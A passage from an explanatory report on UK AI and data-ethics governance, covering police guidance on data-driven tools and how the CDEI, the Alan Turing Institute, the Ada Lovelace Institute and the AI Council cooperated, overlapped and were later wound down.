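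The guidance was weaker on enforcement. The 2019 paper had said that a code should specify who would scrutinise forces and enforce the standards. The CDEI instead offered "suggestions for good practice", such as keeping a public register of a force's tools. Forces could also seek outside advice on particularly risky projects, but the advisers should not make the decisions. The CDEI did not favour any one type of ethics committee and expected that most projects would not need a specialist one.

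Police Scotland, which was outside the RUSI study, had meanwhile worked with the CDEI on its own data ethics framework. According to the Scottish Police Authority's *Data Ethics Governance Framework* (2022), a paper for a meeting that May, staff would ask eleven questions about every new project and send the riskiest projects for detailed review. The force had already hired a data ethics lead, and an Open Data Institute event page describes a later holder of the post as responsible for implementing the framework. The Scottish Government's *Independent advisory group on new and emerging technologies in policing* records Oswald's warning that the force needed clear oversight to prevent the framework from becoming just "principles on paper".

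The same Scottish paper shows that the guidance for England and Wales was still not final seven months after its date. The NPCC and the police's chief scientific adviser were likely to send it to all UK forces for comment. The plan was then to make it the recommended national standard, and possibly for the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, to turn it into official professional guidance. It is unclear whether the NPCC ever formally adopted it.

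### National guidance in 2026

The College of Policing published two official guidance documents on 17 June 2025, more than five years after Babuta and Oswald had called the need for guidance urgent. It had consulted on both between August and October 2024, according to its *Ethical use of data and technologies guidance* (2024).

The College of Policing's *Data-driven technologies* (2025) covers the adoption of new tools and includes a diagram adapted from the CDEI's guidance. In *Data ethics* (2025), the College sets out principles for using data and tells officers to take account of the NPCC's covenant on AI. A College appendix also refers forces to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the CDEI helped to develop and which they can consult when deciding how much to disclose. The current guidance therefore still includes the CDEI's work, though in an advisory form.

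The College says that its guidance on new tools does not cover individual technologies or the performance figures that forces should collect for them. The RUSI study was also weakest in this area. Unless forces measure errors consistently, it will remain difficult to compare their tools or find out whether those tools treat ethnic groups differently.

The government's main concern in 2026 is that forces adopt technology too slowly and unevenly. In June it launched PoliceAI, a national centre to develop, pilot and spread AI in policing across England and Wales (Walker-Smith, 2026, *PoliceAI*). IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) says the plan could free 3,000 officers for frontline work. The government has also proposed that a new National Police Service buy technology centrally. A national buyer could insist on the access to software that Babuta and Oswald wanted, which a small force might struggle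 to get. But if it bought a biased tool, the bias could spread to every force.

The campaign group Liberty does not think guidance is enough. Its *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls predictive policing algorithms discriminatory and asks for compulsory independent testing, binding rules on data and a regulator to enforce them. Parliament is also looking at the subject again. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), announced on 25 November, will examine how forces use new technologies and whether these deliver the intended benefits.

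## How did the CDEI work with, and differ from, the Turing, Ada and the AI Council?

The CDEI, the Turing, Ada and the AI Council all did research or gave advice without legal powers, so they had to work out who should do what. The Royal Society and the British Academy had asked for a single body to oversee data governance. Two bodies followed, the CDEI inside government and Ada outside it, according to the Royal Society's *Data ownership rights and controls*.

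### Ada's proposal

Ada suggested a division of labour before the CDEI had a board. In its reply of 5 September 2018 to the government's consultation, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2018) proposed that government, regulators and practitioners should take main responsibility for "readily identifiable" issues. Ada would concentrate on long-term research and public deliberation, independently of government, and share what it learned with the CDEI. It wanted only modest changes to the CDEI's draft role and supported the plan for regular reports to Parliament, which ministers later dropped.

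Ada did carry out long-term research. Its Rethinking Data project began in 2020 and led to Pavel (2022), *Rethinking data and rebalancing digital power*, which considers what rules and institutions could shift power over data towards the public. But in *Our Strategy 2019–2020*, Ada also promised work on issues already in the news. One was biometrics, including facial recognition, which already faced legal challenges. Ada planned a council of 60 members of the public on biometrics and an independent legal review led by the barrister Matthew Ryder.

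The CDEI began with the kind of work Ada had expected, reviewing online targeting and algorithmic bias at ministers' request. It also looked further ahead in its *AI Barometer* of June 2020, which compared the opportunities and risks of AI in five sectors. After that it increasingly helped public bodies with specific projects. Its *Two year review* (2021) mentions work on the NHS contact-tracing app and on ethical principles for the Ministry of Defence. The CDEI's staff grew from three in 2018 to 46 in 2021, and its annual budget from £2.5 million in 2019/20 to £4.5 million in 2021/22. The Nuffield Foundation had initially committed £5 million to Ada over five years.

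In practice, the CDEI and Ada both worked on urgent problems. The main difference was that the CDEI often worked with the officials who were building or buying a system, while Ada studied such systems from outside.

### People in common

The Turing was one of Ada's founding partners, and several people held posts in more than one of the four bodies.

| Person | CDEI | The Turing | Ada | AI Council |
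|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luciano Floridi | Board member | Chair of data ethics group | | |
| Adrian Weller | Board member | Programme director for AI | | |
| Steven Croft, Bishop of Oxford | Board member | | Member of Rethinking Data project | |
| Sir Alan Wilson | | Director of special projects | Executive chair until March 2020 | |
| Helen Margetts | | Programme director for public policy | Board member | |
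| Sir Adrian Smith | | Chief executive | | Member |
| Dame Wendy Hall | | | Chair from 2020 | Member |
| Michael Birtwistle | Former staff member | | Associate director in 2023 | |

Weller still held both posts when helping to present the bias review in March 2021, according to the CDEI's slides. Croft declared both roles in a debate reproduced in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford calls for agreed principles* (2020). ITPro's *Expert appointments boost government's AI Council* reports Smith's appointment. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Birtwistle confirmed having worked at the CDEI.

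These ties probably made cooperation easier, but they also meant that some people were examining bodies they belonged to. In October 2020 a House of Lords inquiry into AI policy questioned Roger Taylor, the CDEI's chair. Two of the questioners, Croft and Baroness Rock, sat on the CDEI's board. Both declared this, and there is no sign that it changed the inquiry's findings, but it made the inquiry less independent of the CDEI.

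### What they did together

The CDEI developed the algorithmic transparency standard mainly with other parts of government. When it published the bias review, it was already helping the Government Digital Service to pilot an approach, according to Research Live's *CDEI calls for transparency and guidance on algorithms*. It then worked with the Central Digital and Data Office and the research firm BritainThinks, which asked members of the public what information about a public body's algorithms would be useful. The CDEI did not list the Turing or Ada as partners in this exercise.

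Carly Kind, then Ada's director, favoured a stronger approach. In the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), she praised Canada for requiring public bodies to assess an algorithm's impact before they buy or deploy it. The British standard focuses instead on publishing information. In May 2022 Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, complained that there seemed to be no way to make central or local government comply with it (Hansard, 2022).

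The CDEI, the Turing and Ada ran separate but complementary programmes on AI assurance. The CDEI wanted to encourage a market in assurance services. It found that companies were starting to offer them but that people disagreed on how to judge whether a system was fair or safe. The Turing led the AI Standards Hub, a partnership with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. Ada worked with the charity DataKind UK on ways to audit algorithms. An assurance firm would need both agreed standards and good auditing methods.

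The CDEI and Ada also both advised a Northumbria University study of data-driven responses to Covid-19. omddac's *Project partners* says that the partners gave expert input and strategic advice on the study's outputs. The cooperation was modest, since other researchers carried out the study.

### Two ways of asking the public

The CDEI, Ada and the Turing all studied public opinion. The CDEI published a tracker survey in early 2022 on attitudes to data and what makes people trust its use. A tracker can show whether opinion is changing. Ada and the Turing ran a survey together on attitudes to AI. Ada also used citizens' juries and similar groups, whose members hear evidence and discuss it before giving their views, to learn what people think once they know more about a subject. In 2018 Ada had warned the government that juries would not suit every question.

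Taylor and Kind drew different conclusions from such work when they appeared together before the House of Lords Liaison Committee. Croft asked them whether Britain had the right balance between individual privacy and using data for the public good. Kind called this a "false dichotomy". In Ada's research, people were happy for the authorities to use their data against Covid-19 but also wanted guarantees of their rights. Taylor said that research repeatedly found people "more concerned about the public benefit than about privacy protection". Taylor agreed that better technology could greatly reduce the conflict between privacy and public benefit, but thought it misleading to suggest that the conflict could disappear.

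Both could be right, because Kind was describing what people wanted and Taylor what an organisation could offer them. But the difference could affect policy, because a minister who thinks the public mainly wants benefits has less reason to strengthen privacy rules.

The government later used the CDEI's findings to support its own policy. In the May 2022 debate, the minister Lord Parkinson said the CDEI's early work showed that people tended to focus on bad experiences of data use. He then described the government's plan to "rebalance" this perception so that people would also see the opportunities. The same finding could have supported a case for preventing more of the bad experiences.

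### A critical response to the bias review

On 27 November 2020, the day the CDEI published its bias review, the Ada Lovelace Institute published a response on its website, *Accountability for algorithms* (2020). It was a guest article by the head of the Institute for the Future of Work, a separate research body, so it should not be read as Ada's official position. The writer was also one of the review's three independent advisers and declared this.

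The article praised the CDEI's review for asking organisations to look for bias before and during the use of an algorithm, instead of waiting for complaints from individuals with little information about what had happened. The review also recognised that algorithms could harm whole groups by carrying past inequalities into future decisions, and the article called this recognition a "milestone". It also praised the review's recommendation of a compulsory duty of transparency for the public sector.

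But the writer thought the review should have extended this duty to private companies, and called its reliance on guidance and coordination its "Achilles' heel". The writer thought voluntary measures had already failed and even statutory guidance would not be enough. The Institute for the Future of Work wanted an Accountability for Algorithms Act, which would require organisations to assess an algorithm's effects on equality and make adjustments if they found harm. The institute had published its own report on the subject a month earlier, so it was partly promoting an existing proposal. Its argument was still reasonable, because an employer that benefits from a biased hiring tool has little reason to follow voluntary advice.

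Kind had been more cautious six weeks earlier. She told the Lords that the existing rules had several limitations, but this did not mean Parliament should "rush to legislate now". She still wanted a way to check that a technology was ready before anyone used it on the public. Taylor thought the larger problem was that organisations did not know how to apply existing laws to AI.

The CDEI does not seem to have replied to the article directly. In its *Two year review* the following July, it still favoured helping existing regulators over creating a new one for AI. In February 2021 DCMS said only that the government would respond to the bias review's recommendations "in due course".

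### The AI Council

The AI Council supported the growth of the AI industry and encouraged other businesses to adopt AI, according to the UK government's *AI Council*. Like the CDEI, it was non-statutory under the government's *AI Council Terms of Reference*. But the CDEI had staff to carry out reviews, whereas the council relied on the Office for AI as its secretariat.

The AI Council's main product was the *AI Roadmap* of January 2021, which recommended a national AI strategy. The government published one later that year. When the council ended, the government said the council's advice had played a key role in both that strategy and the 2023 white paper on AI regulation. The government also listed data ethics and regulation among the council's subjects, so its remit overlapped with the CDEI's.

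The council worked with Ada on data stewardship, which means looking after data on behalf of other people. A 2017 government review by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti had made "data trusts" its first recommendation, but it was unclear what legal form they should take. Hall led the working group that tried to answer this, as Out-Law's *Responsible data stewardship 'could unlock economic and social value'* reports, and by then also chaired Ada. The group's report, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021), appeared that March and examined three approaches:

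- In a data trust, independent trustees manage data and have a legal duty to act in the interests of its beneficiaries.
- In a data cooperative, members pool their data and decide together how others may use it.
- Under corporate and contractual arrangements, organisations set the rules through a company's structure or an agreement between the parties.

DCMS hoped the project would lead to a reusable legal framework. Progress was slow. In May 2022 Clement-Jones praised the work of Ada and the Open Data Institute, a non-profit that promotes trustworthy uses of data, but said guidance on legal structures was urgently needed. Parkinson replied that the Open Data Institute and a University of Cambridge initiative were running pilots. By then the CDEI had also made new forms of data stewardship a priority. At least five organisations were therefore working on closely related problems, some through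 research and others through practical tests.

### Could anyone coordinate them?

The Lords' follow-up inquiry considered this kind of overlap. Taylor told it that the CDEI, the ICO, the Office for AI and the AI Council spoke regularly and that coordination was going well. Simon McDougall, the deputy information commissioner, broadly agreed and described a recent joint session between the ICO and Ada on Covid-19 health certificates. Kind saw a bigger gap between central government, which was issuing principles, and councils, which lacked the money and support to apply them. All three worked for bodies in the system they were assessing, so they had some reason to be positive about it.

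Ministers defended the spread of responsibilities at another House of Lords Liaison Committee session the same day. Amanda Solloway, the science minister, had asked officials to draw up a chart because she "was not quite sure where everything sat". Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, accepted that the chart looked complicated but called the arrangement a strength, arguing that other departments might lose interest if one minister were responsible for AI. Her point is fair for government departments, but it does not explain why several advisory bodies should work on the same subject.

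The inquiry published its conclusions that December. According to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), it thought the government had done well to establish a range of advisory bodies but wanted "more and better coordination". It called for a Cabinet committee to oversee AI policy and, as its first task, commission a five-year strategy covering whether the existing bodies and their responsibilities were sufficient. The inquiry also wanted the CDEI to publish national standards for developing and using AI ethically.

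In its February 2021 reply, DCMS explained how departments shared responsibility and said that a future strategy would consider the case for a Cabinet committee. DCMS was still deciding what the CDEI's functions should be, more than two years after the CDEI's launch. The government published the strategy but, as Clement-Jones told the Lords in 2022, did not agree to create the committee.

A Cabinet committee could have settled disputes between departments and given the CDEI and the AI Council clearer tasks, but it could not have directed Ada, which was valuable partly because it chose its own subjects.

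### The end of the outside advisers

The AI Council held its last meeting on 21 June 2023. According to Carter's *UK Gov Establishing “Wider Group of Expertise” In Lieu of AI Council*, its members had fixed terms of up to three years. The government invited them to become individual advisers to DSIT and said it would set up a wider group of experts.

That October, Hall described the change less favourably in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). She said the government had disbanded the council, the CDEI's board had been "quietly let go in August", and "no independent advisory board" now took national AI strategy to the government. Hall no longer received regular updates and did not know whether she was still the government's AI skills champion. She thought ministers had become too focused on the safety of the most advanced models and were neglecting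 matters such as skills. She wanted a new council with a broad remit, possibly with different members.

Hall, a former member, was obviously attached to the council, but ministers could have appointed new members when the old terms ended and chose not to. Individual advisers are also a weaker check on government, because officials can consult them one at a time and choose the questions. A council can agree on a position and publish it, as the AI Council did with its roadmap.

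The government has since formed at least one new group. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* lists Neil Lawrence, the CDEI's last chair, among its outside members. The panel advises a single government service, so it is narrower than the council Hall wanted.

### Inside or outside government

The CDEI's closeness to ministers gave it access that Ada would have struggled to get. It could advise on the contact-tracing app during the rollout, and on the Ministry of Defence's principles before the ministry adopted them. Ministers also commissioned its advice on online targeting, which recommended giving a regulator powers to audit platforms' algorithms. The CDEI itself said that the draft Online Safety Bill had taken up the "spirit" of these recommendations, though others were calling for similar measures.

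Ada was freer to criticise. Kind told the Lords in 2020 that the government's data strategy wrongly equated innovation with lighter regulation, and that ministers were talking less about leading the world in ethical AI. In 2023, Florian Ostmann of the Turing said the institute broadly welcomed the government's plan to rely on existing regulators for AI, though he thought it demanding. Birtwistle said Ada's research strongly indicated that Britain did not yet have what the plan needed to work, such as well-funded regulators covering every area AI would affect.

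The CDEI could also criticise policy, and its call for compulsory transparency in the public sector went further than the government had. Its weakness was that ministers agreed its work programme, controlled its budget and could end its board. Ada did not depend on ministers in this way, but while they had promised to respond to the CDEI's recommendations, they had made no such promise about Ada's reports.

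Katherine Holden of techUK, a technology trade association with about 1,000 members, told the Communications and Digital Committee in 2023 that the body coordinating AI regulators should be independent of ministers and report almost directly to Parliament.
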